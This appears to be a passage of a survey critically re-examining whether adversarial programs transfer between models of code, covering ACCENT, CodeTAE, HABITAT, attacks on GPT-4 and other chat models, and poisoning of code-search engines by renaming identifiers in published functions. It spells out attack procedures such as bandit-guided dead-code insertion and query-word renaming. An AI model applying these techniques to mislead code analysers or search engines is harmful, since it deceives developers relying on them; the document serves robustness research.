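Zhou and colleagues conclude that ACCENT's programs transfer successfully to every model except Rencos, because the identifiers it finds are important across models. The drops in score are large, but the Rencos row suggests that much of the damage has little to do with weaknesses the models share. Renames chosen by attacking Rencos lowered its own BLEU only from 44.0 to 40.68, but they lowered the other four models' scores by between 43% and 56%. Because the search mostly failed on Rencos, it is unlikely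 to have found a weakness there that the other models share.

A simpler explanation is that these four models rely heavily on names, so almost any renaming hurts them. Random renaming alone lowered scores by 31% to 44% on the three models where Zhou and colleagues tried it. Rencos is probably more stable because renaming two identifiers leaves most of a function's structure unchanged, so Rencos can still retrieve mostly the same examples.

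The graph network's results also fit this explanation. Renames found on the LSTM, the Transformer or CSCG hurt its performance slightly more than renames found by attacking it directly. ACCENT could be searching the graph network poorly, but either way the search gained nothing from access to the target.

The useful measure of transfer is the drop in performance beyond what random renaming causes. On Java, for the three models with a random baseline, renames found on the LSTM, Transformer, GNN or CSCG lowered performance by 13 to 24 percentage points more than random ones, and renames found on Rencos by 7 to 12 points more. Some transfer therefore seems to occur between models that share training data but no weights, although it is far smaller than the total drops.

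On Python, the excess was only 2 to 13 points. The LSTM scored 23.62 BLEU after random renaming and 22.79 after renames found on the graph network. Zhou and colleagues say that ACCENT transfers better than a search adapted from MHM for all models on both datasets. But in their Python results with two renames, the MHM-based search did slightly more damage in 5 of the 20 pairings.

The random baseline is rough because only 31% of its Java rewrites compiled, so Zhou and colleagues did not use it on the two models that need to parse the code. The baseline also picks identifiers at random, while ACCENT looks for the most influential ones. A method's name is often the best clue to what its comment should say, so part of ACCENT's advantage may come from renaming methods more often. A control that renamed the same identifiers to random valid names would separate the effect of which identifiers are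 renamed from the effect of which new names they get.

An average BLEU score also cannot give the conditional transfer rate, which is how often a function that fooled the Transformer also fooled the LSTM. A 50% fall could mean that half the comments became useless or that all of them became somewhat worse. Zhou and colleagues would need to report scores for each function to show this rate.

### Attacking through the pretrained encoder

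Fine-tuned models give the attacker another route, because many of them start from encoders that anyone can download. Earlier transfer attacks generally assumed that the attacker also had suitable training data. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* sorts transfer attacks by how closely the surrogate's data resembles the target's:

- **Same dataset.** Erwin Quiring and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers that identify a program's author, using surrogates with exactly the target's training data.
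- **Same domain.** An attack called SCAD (2021), also on authorship, used surrogates trained on data from the same distribution. Its designers varied how much of the training data the two models shared. Success did not rise steadily with the overlap and was highest at 90%. SCAD also required the surrogate and target to extract similar features from code.
- **Cross-domain.** The surrogate's training data comes from a different distribution, and the attacker may not know the target's task at all.

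Yulong Yang, Haoran Fan and colleagues (2024) developed a cross-domain attack, CodeTAE, in *Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code*. The attacker has a public pretrained encoder but has no data from the target's task and cannot query the target. CodeTAE applies several kinds of semantics-preserving rewrite and generates identifiers with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly scores a pool of candidates and combines and alters the best ones to make new candidates.

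A bare encoder outputs no labels, so the natural way to score candidate rewrites is by how far they move the program's vector. This may fail for two reasons. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a rewrite that moves the public version's vector may move the target's much less. The target's final layer may also be insensitive to the direction of that movement, in which case even a large shift leaves the predicted label unchanged.

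Both problems should be worse when the target has a different architecture. If an attacker searches for adversarial programs on CodeBERT's encoder and the target is a classifier built on CodeT5, the two models don't even share starting weights. Yulong Yang and colleagues report success rates of 30% to 80% across three classification tasks in this cross-domain, cross-architecture setting. If those rates hold up, a public encoder can be a useful surrogate even without the target's data. But the range is too wide to predict the transfer rate for any particular pair of models, and a 30% rate could be impressive on one target yet close to what random renaming achieves on another.

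CodeTAE did much worse when Li and Tang used it as a baseline for their attack, HABITAT. In their experiments, CodeTAE fooled CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on between 5.86% and 17.65% of programs, depending on the model and task. The two sets of experiments may differ in tasks, fine-tuning and the amount of editing allowed, any of which could lower the rate. Telling which result is more typical would require a rerun with matching settings.

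### How HABITAT searches

HABITAT only inserts code and never renames anything. Its basic search works like this:

1. Exclude places where an insertion could break the program, such as import statements, decorators, multi-line strings and lines where indentation matters.
2. Mask each remaining position in turn and measure how far the program's embedding moves. Keep the positions that move it most. Li and Tang settled on three per program.
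3. At each of these positions, choose one of six insertions: a block under `if False`, a loop under `while False`, an unused variable, a function that nothing calls, a comment, or `print("")`.
4. Score the result by the distance the embedding has moved, plus a bonus if the attack succeeded.
5. Use the score to update the choice at each position and try again, stopping at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

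A bandit makes the choice in the third step, with a separate one for each position. It picks the insertion with the highest value of

Q + α √(2 ln t / N)

where Q is the insertion's estimated reward so far, N is the number of times the bandit has tried it, t is the total number of tries, and α sets how strongly the bandit favours exploration. Suppose that α is 1 and that after 20 tries, an `if False` block has an average reward of 1.4 from ten tries and a comment has an average of 1.1 from two. The formula gives about 2.17 for the block and 2.83 for the comment, so the bandit tries the comment next, even though its average is lower. As the number of tries grows, the second term shrinks and the averages matter more.

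HABITAT can also reuse experience from other models. After each successful attack, it stores the best insertion at every position, along with the estimated rewards of all six insertions. When it attacks a different model with the same program, it can start from those stored values. When it has experience from two earlier models, another bandit chooses which model's experience to follow at each position, and 30% of these choices are random. Li and Tang also tried a version called full experience memory, which records failed attacks as well as successful ones.

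This scheme carries over preferences about what to insert and where, and the search then generates a new program for the new model. This differs from transfer as defined at the start, where the same finished program has to fool both models.

Li and Tang list the six insertions in Python, which suits the authorship dataset, but the defect dataset is in C. Most of the insertions have simple C equivalents, but a function definition doesn't if HABITAT places it inside another function, because standard C doesn't allow nested functions. The defect results therefore depend on C versions of the edits, which someone would need to compile.

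### Comparing the search with random insertion

Li and Tang compared the basic search, without borrowed memory, with CodeTAE and with random insertion. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Task | Model attacked | CodeTAE | Random insertion | HABITAT's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 11.24% | 15.96% | 25.53% |
| Authorship | CodeT5 | 5.88% | 15.00% | 22.55% |
| Authorship | UniXcoder | 15.38% | 19.78% | 29.67% |
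| Authorship | Average | 10.83% | 16.88% | 25.92% |
| Defects | CodeBERT | 5.86% | 3.35% | 10.46% |
| Defects | CodeT5 | 17.65% | 19.25% | 40.64% |
| Defects | UniXcoder | 8.23% | 12.03% | 19.62% |
| Defects | Average | 10.58% | 11.54% | 23.57% |

Random insertion beat CodeTAE in five of the six comparisons. On authorship, HABITAT leads CodeTAE by an average of 15 points, but random insertion accounts for about 6 of them, so it is the better baseline for judging the search. HABITAT leads random insertion by an average of about 9 points on authorship and 12 on defects.

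The comparison with CodeTAE may also be uneven. CodeTAE is designed for an attacker who gets no feedback from the target, while HABITAT stops when the target gives a wrong answer. If the random baseline stops in the same way, it too gets several attempts at each program, which alone could explain why it beats CodeTAE.

These rates come from small samples. The authorship percentages mostly fit 94 programs for CodeBERT, 102 for CodeT5 and 91 for UniXcoder. For CodeBERT, that makes 24 successes for the search and 15 for random insertion. When Li and Tang varied the number of positions, the search succeeded 32.98% of the time on CodeBERT with three positions, which would be 31 of 94. The basic search therefore had both 24 and 31 successes with the same number of positions, perhaps because another setting differed. That difference of seven programs is almost as large as the search's lead of nine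 over random insertion.

HABITAT's advantage on CodeT5's defect classifier is much harder to attribute to chance. The percentages there are consistent with 76 successes out of 187 for the search and 36 out of 187 for random insertion.

The authorship edits are also large. With three insertions, the changed code was 28.3% of the program's tokens for CodeBERT, 22.1% for CodeT5 and 64.3% for UniXcoder. On defect detection, where the edits were around 5% or 6% for all three models, UniXcoder's success rate fell by a third. The defect results are better evidence of whether small edits fool these models, if the classifiers are good enough to make those results meaningful.

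### Whose success the reward counts

Li and Tang describe HABITAT as having "absolute zero access to downstream models and tasks", but its success bonus and stopping rule appear to rely on the target's outputs. They don't specify in the bonus formula which model must be fooled. However, an encoder alone produces no labels, and the only classifier they use to define success is the target's. The rates in the table are therefore best read as results of a query-based attack, not transfer rates.

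The bonus's effect depends on its size relative to the distance term. For a single insertion on authorship, the average embedding distance was 217.1 for CodeBERT, 130.3 for CodeT5 and 352.0 for UniXcoder. If the bonus is 1, as the notation suggests, and the program uses the formula without rescaling it, success would barely affect the bandit's choices. The search would then use the target's answers mainly to decide when to stop.

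On defect detection, the distances were only 1.31, 0.85 and 5.17. A success there would more than double a typical reward for CodeT5 and nearly double it for CodeBERT. HABITAT's search also did best relative to random insertion in these two cases, with 2.1 times as many successes on CodeT5 and 3.1 times as many on CodeBERT, compared with about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many in the other four cases. Six comparisons can't settle the matter, but the pattern is what one would expect if the search's success depended largely on feedback from the target. Li and Tang could test this by removing the bonus, stopping after a fixed number of rounds and running each final program on the target once.

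A separate problem is that the defect classifiers' accuracy was near chance, between 44% and 59%. This might be why random insertion alone changed 19.25% of CodeT5's correct answers. It also makes the differences between models hard to interpret. CodeBERT and CodeT5 have similar accuracy, yet the search succeeded nearly four times as often on CodeT5. CodeT5's answers may have been closer to the dividing line between the two labels, or CodeBERT may have given most programs the same label.

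The samples probably also differ between the models. The defect percentages are consistent with samples of 239 correctly classified programs for CodeBERT, 187 for CodeT5 and 158 for UniXcoder. CodeT5 was the most accurate, so it should have had the most correctly classified programs if the test set was shared. Authorship is the sounder test in this respect, because the models were 74% to 78% accurate on a task with many possible labels.

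### Borrowing experience from other models

If two models share weak points, HABITAT should do better on one when it starts with what it learned on the other. Li and Tang tested this on defect detection with eight exploration settings. The table shows how starting with memory from the other model changed the average success rate, in percentage points.

| Model attacked | Own search | Memory from | Successes only | Full memory |
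|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12.45% | CodeT5 | +0.26 | +0.36 |
| CodeBERT | 12.45% | UniXcoder | −0.37 | +0.42 |
| CodeBERT | 12.45% | both | +0.05 | not reported |
| CodeT5 | 41.68% | CodeBERT | −0.77 | −7.86 |
| CodeT5 | 41.68% | UniXcoder | −4.34 | −11.93 |
| CodeT5 | 41.68% | both | +0.50 | not reported |
| UniXcoder | 20.57% | CodeBERT | −0.51 | +0.40 |
| UniXcoder | 20.57% | CodeT5 | −1.43 | −1.27 |
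| UniXcoder | 20.57% | both | −0.63 | not reported |

The best result, a gain of 0.50 points on CodeT5, amounts to about one program out of 187. Li and Tang say that full memory improves transferability compared with keeping only successes, and cite gains of 0.36 to 0.42 points on CodeBERT and UniXcoder. Each of these gains also amounts to about one program. On CodeT5, full memory from UniXcoder lowered the result by about 22 programs.

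That loss may be the most informative result in the table. Full memory includes insertions that failed on UniXcoder, so the search will tend to avoid them on CodeT5. If avoiding them makes the attack much worse, some of them probably work on CodeT5. This would suggest that the two classifiers have rather different weaknesses, although with accuracy so low, possibly neither has learned much about defects.

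For authorship, Li and Tang give approximate peak rates. The attack on CodeBERT reached 35% to 36% with guidance from UniXcoder. Attacks guided by two models reached about 32% on CodeT5 and 34% to 35% on UniXcoder. These rates are roughly 5 to 10 points higher than those for the basic search in the earlier table. But the guided rates are the best from a range of exploration settings, while the earlier ones come from a single setting, and CodeBERT had already reached 32.98% without guidance.

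They are also inconsistent about which kind of guidance works better, saying first that two guides consistently outperform one, then that one often outperforms two for authorship. The authorship results are compatible with a modest benefit from borrowed experience, but a fair test would compare averages over the same settings, as the defect table does.

Even if memory borrowed from attacks on one model clearly failed to help attack another, finished adversarial programs could still transfer between them. A search that can try many insertions on the target may soon find everything the memory could have provided. Two models could also misclassify the same program even if, when attacked separately, they are most sensitive to edits in different places.

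Li and Tang may already have the data to answer the question directly, since they used pairwise success rates to guide the combined search, but they don't publish those rates for CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. They could also test the other two defect classifiers on the roughly 76 programs that fooled CodeT5's, along with matched random insertions. The authorship programs would be a better choice because the defect classifiers are so weak.

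Transfer seems most likely between CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, since one started from the other's weights. Neither Li and Tang nor Zhou and colleagues tested GraphCodeBERT. Yang and colleagues attacked both models with ALERT, but they ran a separate search on each, so their success rates don't show how many adversarial programs found by attacking CodeBERT would also fool GraphCodeBERT.

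## Transfer from small models to large language models

A small surrogate is most useful when the target is a large language model, because attacking a large model directly takes a lot of compute even if its weights are public. But a small surrogate and a commercial chat model usually differ in size, training data and tokenizer, and they often receive the task in different forms, so there is less reason to expect transfer between them than between CodeBERT and CodeT5.

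Zhang and colleagues tested transfer from small models to large language models in 2023, but newer models have long since replaced the ones they used. Their results are now mostly of historical interest, although their headline figure, a 21% success rate on GPT-4, is still a natural one to cite.

### The seq2seq experiment

The surrogate was a seq2seq network with 48 million parameters that predicted a Python function's name from its body. It got only about 25% of names right across its dataset. Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 functions at random from about 2,800 that it had named correctly, so the test covers functions whose names are fairly easy to guess from the code.

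The attack comes from Srikant, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations*. It can rename variables, parameters and object fields, replace `True` or `False` with an equivalent expression, and insert print statements or dead code. Each place where one of these edits is possible is a site, and the search has to decide which sites to change and what to put there. It does both by minimising

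L((1 − z) · P + z · u), with at most k ones in z

where P is the original program, u holds a proposed new token for every site, and z is a list of zeros and ones. A site with a 0 keeps its original token and a site with a 1 gets the new one. L is the attack's loss, which is lower when the surrogate is further from the right name. Zhang and colleagues set k to 5, so the attack could change up to five sites per program.

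Because tokens are either replaced or not, the loss jumps from one choice to the next, and its gradient is a poor guide for the search. Srikant and colleagues therefore smooth the loss by averaging it over small random changes. They report that this, together with choosing the sites well, made the attack nearly 1.5 times as good as the best earlier one. They measured that gain on models whose internals the search can use, so it is not evidence about how well the attack works on other models.

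Zhang and colleagues then asked five language models to name the original and rewritten functions. Each prompt contained an instruction to answer with one word from a list and a few unmodified functions with their names as examples. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right on the original | Of those, wrong on the rewrite | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Right on both |
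|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 670 | 141 | 21.04% | 18–24% | 529 |
| Claude-2 | 596 | 137 | 22.99% | 20–27% | 459 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 474 | 119 | 25.11% | 21–29% | 355 |
| GPT-3.5 | 607 | 179 | 29.49% | 26–33% | 428 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 90 | 48 | 53.33% | 43–63% | 42 |

The gap between GPT-4 and Claude-2 is well within the noise. Each rate covers a different set of programs, so the last column, which counts successes out of the same 1,000 functions, is a fairer comparison. However, it mixes robustness with the ability to name functions at all. On that measure, Claude-Instant-1 does worse than GPT-3.5, despite its lower attack success rate.

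### What the 21% figure leaves out

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can effectively target very large models with adversarial programs from much smaller ones. The GPT-4 figure only weakly supports this, because it includes rewrites that never fooled the small model.

The attack fooled seq2seq on 44.76% of programs, a figure that probably comes from the larger set because it can't be a share of exactly 1,000 programs. If a similar share holds for the 670 functions that GPT-4 named correctly, about 300 of the rewrites fooled seq2seq and about 370 did not. GPT-4's 141 errors could fall anywhere among them. The conditional transfer rate would be 47% if all the errors were among the 300, and zero if they were all among the 370. If GPT-4's errors were unrelated to seq2seq's, the rate would be about 21% in both groups. Anyone with the saved answers could compute the true rate without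 querying GPT-4 again.

The 2023 paper and its 2024 version also lack a random control. This is a pity, because Srikant and colleagues had reported one, a "random replace" row in which both the sites and the new tokens are random. The tool that made the adversarial rewrites could presumably have made matched random ones too.

The 2023 results also give some idea of how easily the models' answers changed. To test a defence, Zhang and colleagues added an instruction to remove any `if false` and print statements before naming the function. They also tried this prompt on the original, unattacked functions. The instruction should have made no difference there, except in the few functions that already contained print statements.

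| Model | Functions first named correctly | Wrong after the attack | Wrong on the original after the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 670 | 141 | 55 |
| Claude-2 | 596 | 137 | 105 |
| Claude-Instant-1 | 474 | 119 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 607 | 179 | 45 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 90 | 48 | 45 |

For the two Claude models, a largely irrelevant sentence in the prompt did about 80% as much damage as the attack. Many of their correct answers were evidently fragile and might have changed with almost any disturbance. The two GPT models were less affected by the sentence, so the rewritten code probably accounted for much of their loss. But changing the prompt is different from randomly rewriting the code, so subtracting one column from the other would not give an estimate of transfer. Five random edits might have caused errors in GPT-4 nearly as often as the five selected by the search.

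The input format also makes the rates harder to interpret. Besides removing the indentation, the conversion for seq2seq split names at their underscores and dropped quotation marks and the commas between parameters. For example, GPT-4 received the line `self.application_name = application_name` as `self . application name = application name`. The original programs were converted in the same way, and the examples in the prompt would have shown the models what to expect. The format alone therefore can't explain the errors.

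It could, however, have made inserted dead code more harmful than it would be in a real file. Python uses indentation to mark where a block ends. In a string like `if false : traverse = 1 self . port = int ( port )`, nothing shows whether the second assignment belongs to the dead branch. A model that treated it as dead would ignore a line that runs, an understandable error given the ambiguous input. In the one example that Zhang and colleagues print, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the indentation correctly when asked to clean up the code, so this error may not have been common. Rerunning the test on properly formatted files would show whether it was.

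The prompts also simplified the task by shortening the list of permitted answers. The dataset has about 14,000 function names, too many for GPT-3.5's limit of 4,096 tokens, so each prompt offered 500: the right one and 499 drawn at random. Using the full list could raise or lower the measured success rates. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter list makes the task easier and that their rates are therefore lower bounds. This is plausible for any given program, because a random list rarely contains a close synonym of the right name. But the full list would also change which programs are included in the rate. GPT-4 would have misnamed some functions that it named correctly from 500 options, and these are probably among the easiest to disrupt with adversarial changes. Removing them from the denominator could lower the success rate.

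### What the 2024 version adds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, repeat the same transfer results and leave out the earlier tests in which models could answer "I don't know". The main addition is an attack that doesn't use seq2seq at all:

1. Ask a language model for a word that means the opposite of the function's correct name.
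2. Give the function that opposite name and insert print statements with blanks at random places in its body.
3. Ask the language model to fill in the blanks.
4. Delete the function's name and ask for a new one.

With one print statement, the attack made GPT-3.5 misname 40.69% of the functions it had first named correctly; the figure for GPT-4 was 18.66%. With five, the rates were 50.91% and 21.94%. Each model seems to have generated the rewritten programs it was tested on, so these rates don't measure transfer.

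Five misleading print statements caused 147 errors on GPT-4 and 309 on GPT-3.5, while the programs found on seq2seq caused 141 and 179. The print statements came from a simple recipe that used no gradients and didn't check whether a rewrite had worked, whereas the seq2seq search had full access to its surrogate's weights. The recipe starts from the right answer and is designed to mislead, so it isn't a substitute for a random control. But the results suggest that a few distracting words may be enough to produce error rates like these, whether or not seq2seq and GPT-4 share any particular weakness.

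### HABITAT's programs on three large models of code

Li and Tang tested the programs that HABITAT had produced by attacking UniXcoder, CodeBERT and CodeT5 on CodeLlama-7B, StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B, all decoder-only models trained on code. They asked each model whether the original program and the rewrite were functionally equivalent, and told it to ignore comments, unused functions and variables, and code that never runs. They counted an answer of "no" as a successful attack.

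The program counts in this table are again inferred from the percentages.

| Programs from | Surrogate | Programs | CodeLlama-7B | StarCoder | StarCoder2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | UniXcoder | 88 | 28.41% | 6.82% | 7.95% |
| Authorship | CodeBERT | 95 | 16.84% | 9.47% | 15.79% |
| Authorship | CodeT5 | 101 | 41.58% | 9.90% | 6.93% |
| Defects | UniXcoder | 158 | 64.56% | 3.16% | 15.82% |
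| Defects | CodeBERT | 239 | 57.74% | 5.86% | 23.43% |
| Defects | CodeT5 | 187 | 55.61% | 9.09% | 25.67% |

(Li and Tang print 6.72% for StarCoder in the first row, but the recall beside it implies 6.82%.)

The highest and lowest rates, 64.56% and 3.16%, come from the same 158 programs. CodeLlama returned "no" for 102 of them and StarCoder for 5. Li and Tang attribute the gap to fundamental differences in architecture and suggest that larger models may be more vulnerable. Their results don't fit the second idea very well, because StarCoder, the largest of the three models at about 15 billion parameters, had the lowest rate in five of the six rows.

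A simpler possibility is that CodeLlama tends to answer "no" and StarCoder tends to answer "yes", whatever the programs. Every pair in the test appears to have been equivalent. Li and Tang define the attack success rate as 1 minus precision, but the printed rates equal 1 minus recall, the share of equivalent pairs that the model rejected. The printed F1 scores (a combination of precision and recall) match a precision of 100%, as expected if the test had no non-equivalent pairs. In such a test, always answering "yes" gives an attack success rate of 0%, which looks like perfect robustness, and always answering "no" gives 100%. StarCoder and StarCoder2-3B were built mainly to continue code, not to answer questions about it, so a strong default answer would not be surprising.

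The surrogates' own results are also evidence against transfer. The table's counts match all the programs that HABITAT attacked, including those where it failed. HABITAT fooled UniXcoder's defect classifier on about 20% of programs, or roughly 32 of the 158. Even if all 32 were among CodeLlama's 102 "no" answers, about 70 of those answers concerned rewrites that hadn't fooled UniXcoder. The mismatch is greater for CodeBERT, with around 30 successes on the surrogate and 138 on CodeLlama. Most of CodeLlama's rejections therefore can't have come from a weakness that the search had exploited in the surrogate.

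Some of the "no" answers may have been right, because HABITAT's print statements add blank lines to the output, and the instruction to ignore unused and unreachable code doesn't cover these statements.

To measure the effect of the adversarial edits, an experimenter would need to ask the same question about several versions of each program:

- **An exact copy.** Any "no" here is a plain error and shows the model's default.
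- **A benign rewrite**, which serves as the matched random control.
- **The adversarial rewrite.**
- **A version with a real change in behaviour**, such as a flipped comparison, to check that the model can tell the difference.

The useful figure is the share of "no" answers for adversarial rewrites minus the share for benign ones. If CodeLlama also rejected 60% of the benign rewrites, for instance, its treatment of inserted code in general would explain almost all of its 64.56%. The experimenter should also run the pairs in both orders, since a model's answer may depend on which program comes first.

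### Transfer between large models

Instead of a small surrogate, an attacker can search for adversarial programs on one large language model and try them on another, so that the surrogate and target are more alike in size and training. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust Me, I Know This Function* that misleading programs transfer between GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0.

*Acoda* (2026) examines whether its method for protecting code from analysis by language models transfers to other model families and to newer versions of the models it was run on. Its targets include GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. The highest success rate was 70%. Smaller models were generally easier to affect, though Qwen2.5-Coder was an exception.

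Those rates include refusals. GPT-4o declined to analyse the rewritten code in over 40% of cases, which *Acoda* attributes to safety training that the rewrites easily trigger. A refusal works as well as a mistake for someone who wants to stop a model from analysing their code, but it is not evidence that two models misread a program in the same way. Transfer to a newer version of the same model is also an easier test than transfer to an unrelated model, because the two versions may share training data or even weights, much as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT do.

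The surrogate's size appears to matter much more for some large targets than for others. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found that success on a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 6–7% with surrogates of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to 26.94% with one of 14 billion. On GPT-5-mini, a stronger surrogate raised success only from 10.62% to 13.4%.

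### Models of 2026

Research on adversarial programs has been slow to move to current models. In *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) present an attack in which a large language model proposes the edits, but they attack CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5. The attack also queries its target throughout the search, so the paper reports no transfer rates.

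*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how rewrites affect current models, but it doesn't involve transfer either. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as agents, which work through a codebase in many steps using tools. The agents had to find a known vulnerability in code that Zhu and colleagues had rewritten without changing its tested behaviour. Average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on the rewritten code.

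Nobody searched for these rewrites on a surrogate or selected them because they fooled a model. They occasionally helped the model being tested. One kind raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 16.7% to 26.7%. Zhu and colleagues also tried the older sort of rewrite, including renaming and adding unreachable code, on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its success rate fell from 63.3% to 49.7%.

Task selection may explain part of these drops. Zhu and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved on the original code, which favours the originals if success depends partly on luck or on the exact wording of the code. Even so, rewrites made without any search caused drops of more than ten percentage points, which suggests that transfer tests on current models still need a random control.

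No published experiment appears to have checked whether adversarial programs found on CodeBERT, CodeT5 or another small model of code also fool any of the six models that Zhu and colleagues tested. Transfer to those six from other large models also seems untested. The newest target in the transfer experiments described so far is GPT-5-mini, released in August 2025. GPT-4's 21% can't be used to predict the result for a model released three years later.

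Closing this gap would take little work, at least for short functions. Testing 1,000 functions would take 3,000 short queries to a current model, one each for the original, an adversarial rewrite and a random rewrite of every function, plus another 1,000 to run the originals a second time.

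## Transfer between code-search models

A code-search engine computes a vector for every stored function in advance, then ranks the functions by how closely their vectors match the vector of a programmer's query. An attacker takes a function unrelated to a query, renames identifiers in it until it scores highly for that query, and publishes it where the engine will index it. Transfer here means a rise in similarity on the target model rather than a changed label.

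The attack in *Vulnerable Code Search* changes only identifiers. In one C++ example, the query describes copying one string to another, while the function reverses a buffer. A search on CodeT5+ changed the line `t = s[ix]` to `output = reference[assignment]`. The function's similarity to the query rose from 0.39 to 0.65 on CodeT5+, and from 0.10 to 0.51 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

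All three new names are words from the query. The search may have found a weakness that CodeT5+ and Nomic share, or it may just have copied the query's words into the code, which could raise the score on almost any search model.

### How the search chooses names

Like DAMP, the search uses gradients, which here show how the similarity score responds to small changes in each token's vector. Multiplying the change in the vector by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another. Every occurrence of an identifier has to change together, so the search adds up the gradients g at all k positions where the old token appears in it:

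influence = (e_new − e_old) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_k)

Here e_old and e_new are the vectors of the old and new tokens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the variable `tab` occurs twice and has the vector (0.5, 0). The gradients at its two positions are (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.2, 0.1), which add up to (−0.1, 0.3). The query contains the word "load", and the search is comparing two replacements:

| New token | Vector | Change from `tab` | Influence | Reward for closeness to "load" | Total |
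|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `load` | (0.5, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.300 | 0.125 | 0.425 |
| `gpu` | (−1.5, 0.5) | (−2, 0.5) | 0.350 | −0.025 | 0.325 |

Based on influence alone, the search would choose `gpu`. This token would lower the score by 0.1 at the first position but raise it by 0.45 at the second, so the search needs to consider the sum of the two changes.

Adding the reward in the fifth column reverses the choice. For each candidate, the search finds the query token whose vector has the largest inner product with the candidate's, multiplies that product by a constant α, and adds the result to the influence. With α at 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the reward for `load` is 0.1 × 1.25. A word from the query will usually get a high reward because its vector is compared with itself.

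Different identifiers must also get different new names, and a new name must have at least as many underscores or capital letters as the old one, so `write_fits` can become `load_fast` but not `loadfast`. A parser then checks that the syntax tree still has the same structure. This check wouldn't detect calls in other files that still use a renamed function's old name, although an attacker who publishes a whole repository could rename those calls as well.

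Swapping a token is a large change, so the first-order estimate can be wrong. The search therefore runs for five rounds, measures the actual similarity on the surrogate after each, and keeps the best version, or the original if none improves on it.

This selection doesn't use the targets, which makes the test cleaner than HABITAT's. The group looked at results on OASIS and Nomic when choosing α, but with CodeT5+ alone they would have chosen the same value from the four they tried.

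### Gains on four models

The surrogates were CodeT5+, with 110 million parameters, and OASIS, with 1.5 billion. *OASIS* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model partly on near misses, which are functions from the same repository with graded similarity labels, to make it depend less on superficial word overlap. The other two targets were Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model. Nomic-embed-code was fine-tuned on a dataset that *CoRNStack* (2024) describes as having 21 million examples, each pairing a query with matching and non-matching code.

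The experiment used 10,000 query-function pairs from each of two datasets. CosQA has 500 web queries and 500 Python functions. The C++ pairs come from the benchmark introduced in *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the average rise in similarity, multiplied by 100. The percentages, calculated from the published averages, compare each rise with the model's normal gap between right answers and irrelevant functions.

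| Dataset | Surrogate | CodeT5+ | OASIS | Nomic | Voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosQA | CodeT5+ | 38.86 (116%) | 18.15 (85%) | 39.25 (99%) | 27.13 (81%) |
| CosQA | OASIS | 23.23 (69%) | 13.68 (64%) | 28.37 (71%) | 19.04 (57%) |
| CLARC | CodeT5+ | 26.60 (98%) | 13.10 (42%) | 24.66 (51%) | 13.96 (41%) |
| CLARC | OASIS | 12.78 (47%) | 9.21 (30%) | 15.79 (33%) | 8.80 (26%) |

The rises are given as percentages of the gap between right answers and irrelevant functions because the models use different parts of the similarity scale. On CosQA, Nomic's average score is 41.77 for right answers and 1.95 for irrelevant functions, a gap of almost 40 points, while the gap for OASIS is only 21. A rise of 18 points therefore matters more on OASIS than on Nomic. At 100%, an average irrelevant function would score as high as an average right answer.

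By this measure, names found on CodeT5+ transfer very well on CosQA and about half as well on CLARC. On both datasets, they also raise OASIS's scores more than names found by attacking OASIS directly. *Vulnerable Code Search* suggests that OASIS's compressed scale and more robust training explain its smaller gains, but neither can explain why names found on CodeT5+ work better on OASIS than names found on OASIS itself. One possible reason is the setting of α. The reward depends on the size of a model's token vectors, and the group tuned α with CodeT5+ as the surrogate, so the search on OASIS may have given query words too little weight.

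Similarity also rose on Nomic for 99.96% of the CosQA pairs whose similarity rose on CodeT5+. This percentage includes even tiny rises, so the size of the gains is more informative.

The correlation between gains on the surrogate and gains on the target measures whether the pairs that gained most on one also tended to gain most on the other. With CodeT5+ as the surrogate and Nomic as the target, the Pearson correlation on CosQA was 0.62, so gains on CodeT5+ account for about 39% of the variation in gains on Nomic (0.62 squared). With OASIS as the surrogate, the correlations were 0.85 for Nomic and 0.88 for Voyage. An attacker could exploit this correlation by generating many rewrites and publishing only those that score best on the surrogate.

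A high correlation is weaker evidence that the models share a weakness. Functions differ in how many identifiers can be renamed, which would make gains rise and fall together on any two models that are sensitive to names. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the transferred gains, since it would be the same if every gain on Nomic were a tenth as large.

### From similarity to search rank

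To test the effect on rankings, the group took each query in turn, rewrote 10% of the irrelevant functions to match it, and ranked the whole collection again. On CosQA, that meant rewriting about 50 functions per query. They also tried 1%, or five functions. The table shows the fall in mean reciprocal rank, in points out of 100, with CodeT5+ as the surrogate throughout.

| Model | CosQA, 10% per query | CosQA, 1% per query | CLARC, 10% per query | Shared CosQA corpus |
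|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 72.29 | 53.54 | 56.68 | 38.2 |
| OASIS | 74.58 | 44.29 | 20.59 | 11.9 |
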